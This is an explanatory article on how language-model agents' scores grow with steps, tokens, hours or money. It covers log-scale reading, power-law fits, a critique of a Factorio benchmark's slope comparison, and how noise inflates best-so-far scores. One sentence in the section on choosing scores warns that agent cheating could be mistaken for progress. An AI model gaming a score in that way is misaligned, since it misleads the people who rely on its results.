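# How Language-Model Agents Improve with More Steps: Log-Scale Reward Curves and What They Say about Future Capability

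## What a curve of reward against steps shows

A reward curve plots a language-model agent's performance on a task against the steps, hours, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) it has used. Researchers draw such curves mostly for tasks where a better result is always possible, and they usually put one or both axes on a logarithmic scale. They use the curves to rank models, compare agents with human experts and forecast how later models will perform. These uses depend on reading the curves correctly, which can be difficult because the same run can appear to have stalled on one scale and to be improving steadily on another.

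### An agent and a slow program

Suppose a delivery firm has a program that takes 96 seconds to plan the next day's routes, and an engineer asks a language model to make it faster without changing the routes. The model can only produce text, so other software has to run the commands it writes, supply tools such as a file editor, keep a record of what has happened, and return the results so that the model can write its next command. This software is the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The model and the scaffold, running together in this loop, make up an agent.

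Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a real version of the routing problem in which agents speed up scientific programs, lists every contestant as a model plus a harness. A good curve therefore reflects both, and the same model may well produce a different curve in another harness.

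A step is one action that the agent submits and the response it gets. In the example, the agent might change a function, rebuild the program or time it. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) counts steps the same way in a factory-building video game, where each submission to the game server is one step. Steps are easy to count but vary in size, since reading a short file and launching a twenty-minute test each take one step. Many researchers therefore limit something else, and the limit they choose is called the budget. *AutoLab* (2026), another set of optimisation tasks, limits the clock time an agent has to read, change and run the code and try again, and Liu and colleagues allow eight hours for each run, or attempt at one task.

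The score, or reward, is the number the task assigns to the agent's result. For the routing program, a natural choice is the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that finishes in 48 seconds scores 2. Liu and colleagues instead reward the fraction of the original running time that the agent saves, which gives 0.5 for the same result and can never go above 1. The speedup has no such fixed limit. Planning the routes must take some minimum time, but nobody knows what it is, so in practice the task is open-ended.

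Many edits make the program slower or break it, so a graph of every version the agent tried would be jagged. Researchers therefore tend to plot the best-so-far score, the highest score the run has reached up to that point. *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of day-long tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, defines its curves this way. A best-so-far curve cannot fall, so a rise alone is weak evidence of anything. A score inflated by one lucky timing also stays in the curve permanently.

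Here is an invented run of 10,000 steps on the routing program. Call it run A.

| Steps taken | Best running time (seconds) | Best-so-far score (speedup) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 19.2 |

### What a pass mark would hide

Most software tests are pass-or-fail. If the routing program only has to produce the same routes in less time, run A passes at its first step, and the other 9,999 steps don't change the result. If the program has to be ten times faster, run A fails until some point after step 1,000 and passes from then on. Under that second test, an agent that stopped at a speedup of 9.6 gets the same result as one that achieved nothing.

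Both kinds of loss occur in real benchmarks. *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday programming work, describes near misses in which an agent writes the core of a fix correctly but gets a zero because it fails a few checks, often over output format. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask agents to beat the code that accompanied a published paper. They note that a pass counts the same whether the agent beat that code narrowly or by a wide margin, and they found one of the most inventive solutions only by reading the agents' code.

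*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has no pass mark, because a solution can pass every correctness check and still leave room to improve. Each of its engineering tasks has a floor for missing or invalid work, a baseline for the solution the agent starts from, and a ceiling that estimates what current technology could attain. The score shows where a solution falls on this scale. If an engineer set the ceiling for the routing program at a speedup of 25, a speedup of 13 would be halfway between the baseline of 1 and the ceiling.

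Pass-or-fail checks are still needed, but only to ensure that programs are correct. A program that prints the wrong routes deserves no reward, however fast it runs, so Liu and colleagues give zero to any program that fails their final checks.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, objects that binary pass/fail scoring "throws away information" where richer feedback exists. It adds that its own earlier method, which used such scoring, does not fully specify how much an agent or a person may spend. Any single score is hard to interpret without that limit, since a speedup of 9.6 after a thousand steps is a different result from the same speedup after a million. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore treats capability as a curve over the computation an agent may use, with any one score as a point on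 it.

### How to read a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent adding the same amount, so the gap between 0 and 2,500 is as wide as the gap between 2,500 and 5,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplying by the same factor, so the gap between 10 and 100 is as wide as the gap between 100 and 1,000. Many people saw this scale during the pandemic on the vertical axis of graphs of case numbers, and *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases* also describes the contrast as additive versus multiplicative.

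The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which you raise 10 to get that number. The logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. A logarithmic axis places each number at the position of its logarithm. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, so 2 lies about three-tenths of the way from 1 to 10, and 5 lies about seven-tenths of the way. Formulas often use the natural logarithm, written ln, which is the base-10 logarithm multiplied by about 2.303. Changing the base doesn't change the shape of a curve.

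On a logarithmic axis, the point midway between 1,000 and 10,000 is roughly 3,160, though most people would guess 5,500. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes an experiment in which participants made this sort of mistake, reading the small tick marks on a logarithmic axis as if they were evenly spaced. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, because no power of 10 equals zero. The graph therefore can't show step 0 or, if the reward axis is logarithmic too, any run that scores nothing.

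A logarithmic scale suits budgets because researchers often increase them by a constant factor. Cole and colleagues, for example, run agents at eight time limits, doubling from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it. A logarithmic axis spaces these limits equally, whereas a linear axis would put four of them in the first sixteenth of its width.

### One run on three graphs

When run A is plotted on linear axes, the first four rows of the table fall in the first tenth of the horizontal axis. The curve reaches half its final height there and takes the remaining nine tenths to climb the rest. The first thousand steps raise the score by 8.6, from the unmodified program's 1 to 9.6, and the last thousand add about 0.6. Someone who saw only this graph would probably conclude that the agent could not improve the program much further.

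If the budget axis is logarithmic and the score axis is linear, the five points are evenly spaced across the page, and the score rises by 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 between them. The line bends upwards, with half of its total height in the last quarter of the width, and the same manager might think the agent had begun to improve much faster.

When both axes are logarithmic, the run becomes a straight line, which looks like steady progress. The line is straight because the score doubles each time the number of steps grows tenfold, and every doubling covers the same vertical distance.

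All three graphs are accurate, but plain axes are the right ones for someone deciding whether to pay for more steps. At ten cents a step, run A cost \$1,000, and the last \$100 added 0.6 to the speedup. If the pattern held, doubling the speedup again would cost another \$9,000 and cut the running time from 5 seconds to 2.5. The graph with two logarithmic axes shows whether the agent's returns have diminished in the same regular way throughout or have begun to fall off faster. A flattening line on plain axes doesn't show which has happened, because the line flattens in both cases.

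### The two straight lines

A straight line on a logarithmic budget axis with a plain score axis has the formula

S = a + b ln t

where S is the score and t the budget used, here in steps. The constant a is the score at t = 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and b sets how much the score gains. Each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, about 0.69 times b. This is log-linear growth. Run A does not follow it, but one can invent a run B that does, with the same start and finish: scores of 1.2, 5.7, 10.2, 14.7 and 19.2 at the same five steps. Every tenfold increase adds 4.5, so b is 4.5 divided by 2.303, or about 1.95.

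Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) calls these graphs "log-x charts" and warns that they make progress look better than it is. In more familiar logarithmic charts, such as the one for the number of transistors on a chip, the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that the input must grow exponentially to produce constant gains. Run B takes 9 steps to gain its first 4.5 points and 9,000 steps to gain its last 4.5.

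A straight line on two logarithmic axes has the formula

S = c t^m

which is a power law. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log S = log c + m log t, the equation of a straight line with slope m. The constant c is again the score at t = 1. The exponent m gives the percentage gain in score for each one per cent of extra budget, which economists call an elasticity. With m = 1 the score grows in proportion to the budget, and with m between 0 and 1 each extra step brings less than the one before.

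Two points are enough to compute it:

m = log(S₂ / S₁) / log(t₂ / t₁)

Run A's speedup score rises from 2.4 at step 10 to 9.6 at step 1,000. The score grows by a factor of 4, whose logarithm is 0.602, and the number of steps by a factor of 100, whose logarithm is 2, so m = 0.602 / 2 = 0.301. With this m, 1 per cent more steps raises the score by about 0.3 per cent, and doubling the steps raises it by about 23 per cent (2^0.301 ≈ 1.23).

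The formula gives an exponent for any two points on a rising curve, even if the curve doesn't follow a power law, so it helps to compare several pairs. Every pair in run A gives 0.301. In run B, the first two points give 0.68 and the last two give 0.12, so run B has no single exponent. The result also depends on what counts as zero. If the engineer records the improvement over the original program (a speedup of 2.4 becomes 1.4, and 9.6 becomes 8.6), the calculation for run A gives 0.39, and the straight line becomes a curve. Measuring the slope with a ruler can't replace the calculation, because the two axes may have different scales.

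In a survey of ways to measure agents, METR lists both kinds of straight line as common patterns but says some tasks may show no consistent relationship. Alternatives include the log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling.

### Within a run, between models, across generations

People ask these curves three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The exponent of run A describes how one model's score grows as it works. Researchers can measure this growth along a single run, or start separate runs with different budgets and plot the final score of each. METR cautions that the two methods agree only if the agent's behavior at each moment depends on the past alone. An agent that expects to work for a week may begin differently from one that expects to work for a day.

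Which of two models does better on the same task can depend on how many steps they are given. Suppose a second agent attempts the task from run A, and its reward follows a power law with c = 1.0 and m = 0.34. It starts behind the agent in run A, catches up a little after step 100, and finishes with a reward of 22.9 against 19.2. A comparison of the two therefore has to name the step budget or compare the whole lines.

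A new generation of models may shift the curve to the left, so that each score takes fewer steps, or it may make the curve higher or steeper. These changes happen across model release dates, which t in the two formulas does not measure. For a power law, moving the curve left is the same as moving it up. A successor that needs a tenth of the steps for every score on run A's line also scores twice as much at every step. AISI describes generational change in terms of reach (harder tasks), reliability (more frequent success) and efficiency (fewer tokens), which a graph of one task's average score can blend together. The slope of a single run also does not show how fast the curves move between generations. An exponent of 0.3 describes how another thousand steps would help today's agent, but next year's agent could start from a much higher line with the same exponent.

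## The Factorio experiment that compared models by slope

In March 2025 Hopkins and colleagues had six language models build factories in the video game Factorio and plotted their scores against steps, with both axes logarithmic. They reported that the more capable agents achieved "quantitatively different slopes" on this graph. If a better model starts ahead and has a steeper line, every one per cent of extra steps brings it a larger percentage gain, and its lead keeps widening for as long as the run lasts. The published results don't establish that this happens. The score in this study is also a running total, which changes what a slope means.

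### The game and its Python interface

A Factorio player starts on a map with ore, coal, stone and water but no factory. They dig up the first ore by hand, build drills and furnaces, and connect them by conveyor belt to machines that assemble more complicated goods. Some of these goods are science packs, which laboratories use up to unlock better technology, such as electric drills to replace fuel-burning ones. The traditional goal is to launch a rocket, but players can keep expanding after that because the game never runs out of technologies to research. Hopkins and colleagues say output ranges from about 30 resources a minute early in the game to millions a second in the most advanced factories.

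The agents in the study saw only text, not the game screen, and acted by writing short Python programs instead of using a mouse. The programs could call 23 commands. Ten look things up, such as the nearest ore or the contents of a chest, and the other thirteen change something, for instance by crafting an item or placing a machine. One sample program finds the nearest iron ore, places a drill on it, puts a chest where the drill drops the ore, and checks that the drill is running. In each step, the agent submits one program, and the game runs it and returns whatever it printed, any error messages, the reward and the time on the game's clock. An agent can also save its own functions and call them in later programs, so a step near the end of a run could in principle do the work of many early ones.

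### How the game prices a factory's output

The main measure is the production score, which adds up the value of everything the factory has made and subtracts the value of everything it has used:

PS(t) = Σ V(i) × (P_i(t) − C_i(t))

Here P_i(t) is the number of items of type i that the factory has made by time t, C_i(t) is the number it has consumed, V(i) is the price of one, and Σ sums over all item types. Subtracting consumed items prevents double counting. When a furnace turns iron ore into a plate, the total loses the price of the ore and gains the higher price of the plate.

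Prices come from the game's own formula. Raw materials have fixed prices (3.1 for iron ore, 3.6 for copper ore, 3.0 for coal), and every other item gets its price from its cheapest recipe:

V = C × 1.025^(n − 2) + ln(e + 1) × √C

C is the total value of the ingredients, n is the number of different ingredients, and e is the energy the recipe needs. Suppose a recipe turns one iron ore, worth 3.1, into one plate, and e is 3. The first term is 3.1 / 1.025, which is about 3.02, and the second is ln 4 × √3.1, which is about 2.44, so the plate is worth about 5.5.

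The multiplier for extra ingredients is small, about 10 per cent for a recipe with six. Complicated goods are expensive mostly because they contain many cheaper goods, whose prices already include their own processing costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built a plastics factory that scored 352 with the plastic bars included, while the raw materials alone would have scored 224.

A second measure, milestones, counts the kinds of item an agent has made and the technologies it has researched. Making a thousand iron plates counts as one milestone, the same as making one plate.

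On the forum Hacker News, some experienced players argued that the team should have measured science packs per minute, as builders of very large factories do. Jack Hopkins, posting as noddybear, replied in *Show HN* (2025) that the team tracked this figure but that it stays at zero in the early stages. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so the plot would have left out the early part of every run and any model that never made a science pack.

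### Five thousand steps of open play

In the main experiment, which Hopkins and colleagues call open play, each agent got a generated map and an instruction to build the largest factory possible. Each model had eight runs of 5,000 steps, and the team reported the median so that one unusually good or bad run could not decide the result. The six models, all long since surpassed by newer ones, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

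At every step, the simple scaffold gave the model a command manual, a guide with worked examples, and the last 32 programs with the game's responses. It condensed everything older into a 1,024-token report, less than two pages of text for what might be thousands of steps. According to noddybear, the prompt had room for about 128 exchanges, but including that many brought no improvement over 32.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a median score of 293,206, which was 5.3 times Llama 3.3 70B's 54,998, but the two reached almost the same number of milestones, 28 and 26. Claude's lead therefore came much more from the number and value of the things it made than from their variety. Llama never built a production line with more than three machines or other parts. Claude built and powered a laboratory, made science packs, and unlocked electric mining drills around step 3,000. Its score then grew from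 about 200,000 to 300,000. No model managed to automate electronic circuits, which human players need early in the game.

Some models scored badly in open play partly because they didn't try to build much. Hopkins and colleagues also ran 24 shorter tasks, called lab-play, in which an agent starts with plenty of machines and has to reach a set rate of output. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2 Flash could build simple automated factories in lab-play but rarely tried to in open play. Gemini spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. A low open-play score can therefore reflect poorly chosen goals as well as weak building skill.

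Repeated errors also produced long flat stretches in the curves. Between 30 and 76 per cent of open-play steps ended in a program error, depending on the model. Most errors did little damage, but agents sometimes kept repeating the same failed fix. In one run GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row, starting at step 120, and got the same error message each time. GPT-4o mini twice gave up and asked for a reset, repeating the request more than 200 times in one case. noddybear suspected that repetition makes further repetition more likely, because each failed attempt takes up more of the text the model reads before its next one. With a memory of 32 steps, an agent that has failed the same way 32 times in a row has only those failures in its detailed record.

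A flat stretch is a worse sign here than on the speedup curves of the previous section. A best-so-far speedup stays flat whenever the agent fails to beat its record, but a production score should rise even when the agent does nothing useful, as long as its machines keep running and the game clock keeps moving. A flat production score therefore means that either the factory is adding no net value or hardly any game time is passing.

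The logarithmic axis also distorts how long these stretches look. The 78 steps GPT-4o wasted starting at step 120 take up almost as much width as the last 2,000 steps of the run. A stretch of 78 steps starting at step 4,900 would be too narrow to see.

### What slope means for a running total

The slope at any point on such a curve has a simple interpretation. At step t, one per cent more steps means t/100 more steps. If the factory currently adds r points per step, these steps add r × t/100 points. Dividing by the score S gives the percentage gain:

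m = r / (S / t)

The slope is the factory's current output per step divided by its average output per step so far. An agent with 200,000 points at step 4,000 has averaged 50 points a step. The slope is 1 if its factory now adds 50 points a step, and 2 if it adds 100.

The table applies this to five invented factories.

| Output per step | Slope at step 1,000 | Slope at step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant from the start | 1 | 1 |
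| Constant, then halved after step 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Zero until step 500, then constant | 2 | 1.1 |
| Rising by the same amount every step | 2 | 2 |
| Rising by 0.1 per cent every step | 1.6 | 5.0 |

A factory that never improves has a slope of 1, which an agent in Factorio can get by building a few machines and leaving them alone. The same slope would be excellent for the route-planning program, where the agent has to find a new improvement for every gain. Output that compounds, as in the last row, curves upwards even on two logarithmic axes, so it has no single exponent.

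The third row shows why ranking models by slope can mislead. An agent that wastes its first 500 steps and then builds the same factory as another agent has the steeper line from then on, even though it is behind at every step.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the approximate score of 200,000 near step 3,000 and the final score of 293,206 give

m = log(293,206 / 200,000) / log(5,000 / 3,000) = 0.166 / 0.222 ≈ 0.75

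This exponent is very rough because Hopkins and colleagues give the earlier score and step only in round figures. It would be 0.55 if the score reached 200,000 at step 2,500, and 1.07 if the score reached 200,000 at step 3,500.

Taken at face value, a slope of 0.75 means that output per step fell even as total output rose. Claude earned about 67 points a step over the first 3,000 steps and about 47 a step over the last 2,000. noddybear similarly reported that the agents consistently achieved economic growth but that the team saw no "take off" in which the growth kept compounding.

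This is hard to reconcile with the fact that electric drills raised Claude's production of iron plates. Perhaps the factory was nearly idle just before the drills came into use, so output rose compared with the previous few hundred steps but not with the average since the start. Less game time may also have passed in each of the later steps.

Machines run on the game's clock, but the horizontal axis counts steps, so the amount of game time in each step affects the curve. One of the 23 commands, *sleep*, lets an agent wait a chosen number of seconds while its furnaces smelt. An agent that sleeps for a minute in every step will collect more points per step than one with an identical factory that never waits, and if it sleeps more as the run goes on, its line will also be steeper. Hopkins and colleagues reported the game time elapsed by step 5,000 alongside the final scores, which helps in comparing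 endpoints, but comparing slopes would require the whole curve plotted against game time.

### Whether better models had steeper lines

Hopkins and colleagues observed that weaker models showed promise early in the game but struggled once progress required automation and logistics. This is the best evidence that the models differ in slope, because lines that start close together and then separate have different slopes.

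The size of the difference is unclear because the team published no fitted exponents or margins of error. The final scores don't settle it, since they are consistent with different exponents. If Claude's score was 5.3 times Llama's from the beginning, the two lines were parallel and their exponents were equal. If the two models were level at step 100, Claude's exponent was higher by 0.43 on average.

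In the introduction, Hopkins and colleagues attribute the slopes to the more capable agents investing heavily in research, and name Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as examples. In the results, however, they write that only Claude consistently invested in research. The evidence that research steepens the line therefore comes from one model, and by the estimate above, Claude's slope was below 1 in the period after its most important discovery.

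Six models is a small sample. It is also unclear which models count as "stronger", because DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2 Flash did respectably in lab-play but poorly in open play. If strength is defined by open-play score, the same score can't also be used as evidence that stronger models have steeper lines.

Factorio is also designed so that better machines multiply output and each tier of research needs about twice the resources of the one before, so any player who gets past the early game, human or AI, should see the score climb steeply. Large differences in score are less impressive than they look, because 5.3 times the resources cover only two or three more tiers. A model with a steep line in Factorio might therefore have a shallow one on the routing program, where the easy improvements come first and nothing the agent builds keeps raising the score by itself.

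A curve for competent human players would help separate the game's contribution from the model's, but nobody has measured one with this interface. Hopkins and colleagues said that they outperformed the agents in the same amount of game time, but they left open whether a person could launch a rocket through the Python commands in a reasonable time. noddybear added that people had completed the early lab-play tasks this way, though much more slowly than with a mouse.

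The experiment therefore supports a ranking of the models after 5,000 steps, and gives good reason to think the weaker agents stalled while Claude kept improving. It doesn't show that each model has a characteristic slope that would hold in a longer run or on another task.

### Later versions and newer models

The team's later releases improved the environment but did not revisit the slope comparison. Factorio Learning Environment's *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025) explains that a program that crashes midway leaves a half-built factory behind, and that agents tended to get lost trying to repair it. To deal with these error loops, the May 2025 release added a scaffold that restored the game to its state before the error and let the agent rewrite the program until it worked or the attempts ran out. This backtracking raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate in lab-play from 21.9 to 28.1 per cent.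 The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 29.1 per cent, so changing the scaffold helped nearly as much as changing the model. If backtracking also shortened the flat stretches in open play, it would change a model's slope without any change to the model, but the team reported only lab-play results.

For the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2025, Hopkins and colleagues increased the number of bounded tasks from 24 to 33. They again concluded that agents in open play discovered electric drilling but failed at electronic circuits.

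For release 0.3.0, Hopkins and colleagues tested the strongest models of September 2025, again only in lab-play and with runs of 64 steps. The models could now complete some of the harder half of the tasks, a few of which involve more than a dozen ingredients. Error rates ranged from 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 41 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 often fell into the old loops, while GPT-5 recovered well from errors. Many of the successful agents carried materials by hand or stockpiled them in chests instead of building a fully automated line. The team concluded that, in human terms, the models were still "shockingly bad" at Factorio.

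Cost may be one reason nobody has repeated the open-play comparison. noddybear estimated that the original evaluations cost about \$10,000. New entries to the Factorio Learning Environment's leaderboard wouldn't allow a comparison by slope, which requires scores from several points in a run. Contributors submit only a total production score, the number of milestones and, optionally, the step at which the first electric drill began operating.

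The runs published in 2026 are single demonstrations with other software. In *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), a hobbyist's report from April, the writer spent about an hour getting Claude to place a standard pair of coal drills. By autumn, agents were doing far better. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that finished Minecraft in 27 hours, after 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They passed eleven of the thirteen stages on the way to the final boss in the first 14 hours, then took another 13 to complete the twelfth. A graph of milestones would be flat for those 13 hours, even though the agents were destroying the ten crystals the stage required, one after another.

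On October 31, 2026, Madden (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* that the model had launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with hostile creatures turned off. The agent used Madden's own Python library, which held it to the same limits on reach and vision as a human player. Its progress slowed late in the game, when it failed to connect parts of the factory and instead repeatedly carried supplies between them. In Madden's earlier attempts, GPT-5.5 had failed to use conveyor belts at all.

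Madden's run has no production score to compare with the 2025 results, but it was clearly on a much larger scale. Hopkins and colleagues estimated that a rocket launch takes about ten million raw resources. Even if each resource counted for only one point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing at a slope of 0.75, would have needed about 550,000 steps to reach that total. A newer model launched the rocket 19 months after the original study, having moved on to conveyor belts, science packs and rocket parts.

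## Choosing the score, the budget axis and the checks

In Factorio, a score curve plotted against steps can differ in shape from one plotted against in-game time, and most agent tasks involve a similar choice. Researchers have to decide what to count as budget, what to count as score, and how to avoid mistaking noise or cheating for progress. They should decide before the run, because they can't recover budget data that the software didn't record, and after seeing the results they may be tempted to pick the axis that makes the results look best.

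### Steps, tokens, hours or dollars

Steps are a natural unit for studying how an agent uses feedback, since each step brings one response, but they measure resources badly. At each step the model usually reads the record of the run so far, so late steps cost more than early ones. If every step adds c tokens to the record, n steps require the model to read about

c + 2c + … + nc ≈ cn² / 2

tokens. Tokens then grow with the square of the steps, and a power law with exponent m in steps has exponent m/2 in tokens. Run A, the invented run on the route-planning program, has an exponent of 0.30 against steps and would have 0.15 against tokens.

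In real agents, too, token use tends to grow faster than the number of turns. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgments about scientific ideas, found that raising the message limit from 15 to 30 and 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converted published turn limits into tokens by checking how many tokens its own agents had used by that turn. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, or 34 times the tokens for five times the turns. A scaffold that condenses the older parts of the record, as the Factorio one did, limits this growth.

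Token counts are a closer measure of the computation used, but different kinds of token have very different prices. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at \$20 per million output tokens and \$0.20 per million tokens re-read from a cache of text the model has already processed. Output made up less than 1 per cent of Claude's tokens but about a fifth of its cost. A single token total doesn't show this difference, so it helps to record each kind separately.

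Hours matter to anyone waiting for the result, but how much an agent does in an hour depends partly on the provider's servers. In *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 had far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, which may explain why its later scores strayed from the forecast. *EdgeBench* left the interruptions in because agents also face them in real use. The agent's software also affects how much it does in an hour. METR noticed that letting agents run experiments in parallel roughly doubled how fast they spent money on the model.

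Measuring the budget in money puts all these resources in one unit. But a price cut then moves the whole curve to the left, even though the agent hasn't changed. Recording tokens, hours and prices makes it possible to redraw the curve later.

The choice of budget axis can reverse a ranking. On all of *TreasuryQA Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 took 24.9 hours and cost \$327.91, while GPT-6.1 Sol took 44.4 hours and cost \$129.51. If the two had answered equally well, Claude would rank first by time and GPT first by cost. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much the choice of axis changes an efficiency ranking of 14 models. Replacing output tokens with total tokens barely changed the order on three tests, with rank correlations of at least 0.987 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Replacing output tokens with elapsed time gave a correlation of 0.90 on one test and only 0.27 on another.

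### Counting the experiments

Running the model can account for less than half of an agent's total cost. METR gave each agent 32 graphics processors to run experiments for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. If the share is 80 per cent, a graph of token costs alone would show a \$10,000 run as a \$2,000 run.

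Leaving the cost of experiments out of the budget also favours agents that test more and think less. Suppose one agent spends \$100 on tokens and \$900 on tests, and another reaches the same speedup with \$400 on tokens and \$100 on tests. The first looks four times cheaper if we count only tokens, but it costs twice as much in total.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, used a simple formula for agents that search the web:

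C = token cost + Σ nᵢPᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of times the agent used tool i, and Pᵢ is the price of one use. They set limits in tool calls, since it is hard to predict how many tokens a task will need, but compared agents by how much money each one spent. The difference matters because agents don't always use all the calls they are allowed. When the limit on each tool rose from 30 calls to 100, the average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2.

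### How the score's scale bends the curve

A raw score such as the speedup is easy to understand and needs no reference point. But the average of a speedup and a Factorio production score would be meaningless, so benchmarks with many tasks convert their scores to a common scale, which can change the shape of the curve. The table gives run A's results on four scales. The last column maps a speedup of 1 to 0 and a reference speedup of 25 to 1.

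| Steps | Speedup | Logarithm of speedup | Share of running time saved | Share of the way to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 19.2 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The first two scales give the upward bend and the straight line already described for run A, but the share of time saved flattens even against the logarithm of steps. Judged only by that share, the agent would seem to have little room left to improve.

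The logarithm is the right choice if a doubling is worth the same at any level, but it is undefined for scores of zero or below. Expressing scores as a share of a reference solution allows averaging across tasks, but the choice of reference then affects how much each task counts. With a reference speedup of 50 instead of 25, run A would finish at 0.37 instead of 0.76 and contribute about half as much to the average. If the benchmark also caps scores at the reference, any agent that passes it will appear to plateau even if it keeps improving.

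Some work, such as an essay or a design, has no natural unit of quality. It can be scored with a pairwise rating, like those used in chess, which turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into a number. A given gap between two ratings always means the same chance of winning. The rating ignores margins, so a program that is reliably 1 per cent faster wins as often as one that is ten times faster. The rating also rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts when an agent just guesses and keeps its best guess, so a straight line is not evidence of learning.

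For a probability of success p, METR describes a scale that counts orders of magnitude of error removed:

−log₁₀(1 − p)

This is the "number of nines", on which a success rate of 90 per cent scores 1, 99 per cent scores 2 and 99.9 per cent scores 3. Going from 40 to 45 per cent adds 0.04, while going from 95 to 99.5 per cent adds a full point. The scale makes sense where failures have serious consequences, but it needs many trials when success rates are close to 100 per cent, since an agent that succeeds in all of 100 trials gets an infinite score.

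Applying this formula to run A's share of time saved gives exactly the logarithm of the speedup, because the share of time remaining is one divided by the speedup. The flattened curve becomes a straight line again. Whether an agent's returns are "saturating" therefore depends partly on the scale, and the best guide to choosing one is how much an improvement is worth to the person paying for it.

### One long run or a new run for each budget

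The way to draw a curve with the least compute is to run the agent once with the full budget and record its score along the way. This works well if scoring takes little compute. *EdgeBench*'s software copies the agent's work at fixed intervals and scores the copy without showing the agent the result, so the measurement gives it no extra feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues used a simpler rule. For run i,

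Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 otherwise

where sᵢ is the best score in the run and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. They then averaged over the runs. On a pass-or-fail task, the average is the share of runs that have succeeded within t tokens. With partial credit, the rule understates what small budgets can do. A run that scores 0.6 after one million tokens and 0.7 after five million counts as zero until the five-million mark.

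The alternative is to start a new run for each budget. If each budget is half the next, all the runs together use less than twice the largest budget, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. Separate runs are also independent, whereas one lucky discovery early in a single long run raises every later point on its curve.

The two methods can disagree when the agent plans around its budget. An engineer with a week might rewrite the route planner and have nothing working on the first evening, so the result that evening is a poor guide to what the engineer could do with a one-day budget. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and the scoring rule, but says the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

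Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a ceiling on an agent's score can come from a lack of information about its budget. They told the agent after each tool response how many calls it had used and how many remained, and at the start they advised it how to search with a large or small budget. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten calls per tool answered 12.8 per cent correctly with this notice and 10.3 per cent without it. Without the notice, it needed a limit of 100 calls to reach 12.6 per cent, partly because it often stopped early. With the notice and 100 calls, it reached 14.6 per cent. The differences are small, the results at 100 calls are uncertain by about a point, and the advice may have helped as much as the count.

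### How noise looks like progress

Suppose the agent has cut the route planner's running time to ten seconds and then writes 100 more versions, all equally fast. Each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent. The best-so-far score keeps the fastest timing, so it rises even though the program has not improved.

To find the size of the effect, let Φ(z) be the probability that a single error is below z standard deviations. If the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, all n are below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. The expected size of the largest is σκₙ, where σ is the standard deviation and

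κₙ = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the formula for the bell curve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives values of about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For 100 candidates the value is about 2.51, so the apparent gain is 0.3 × 2.51 ≈ 0.75 per cent.

| Equal versions timed | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.46% |
| 100 | 0.75% |
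| 1,000 | 0.97% |
| 10,000 | 1.16% |

On a logarithmic axis, these points look like an agent improving slowly but steadily. The common approximation √(2 ln n) overstates the effect, giving 0.91 per cent for 100 versions. Hu and Tang warn that it holds only for large n.

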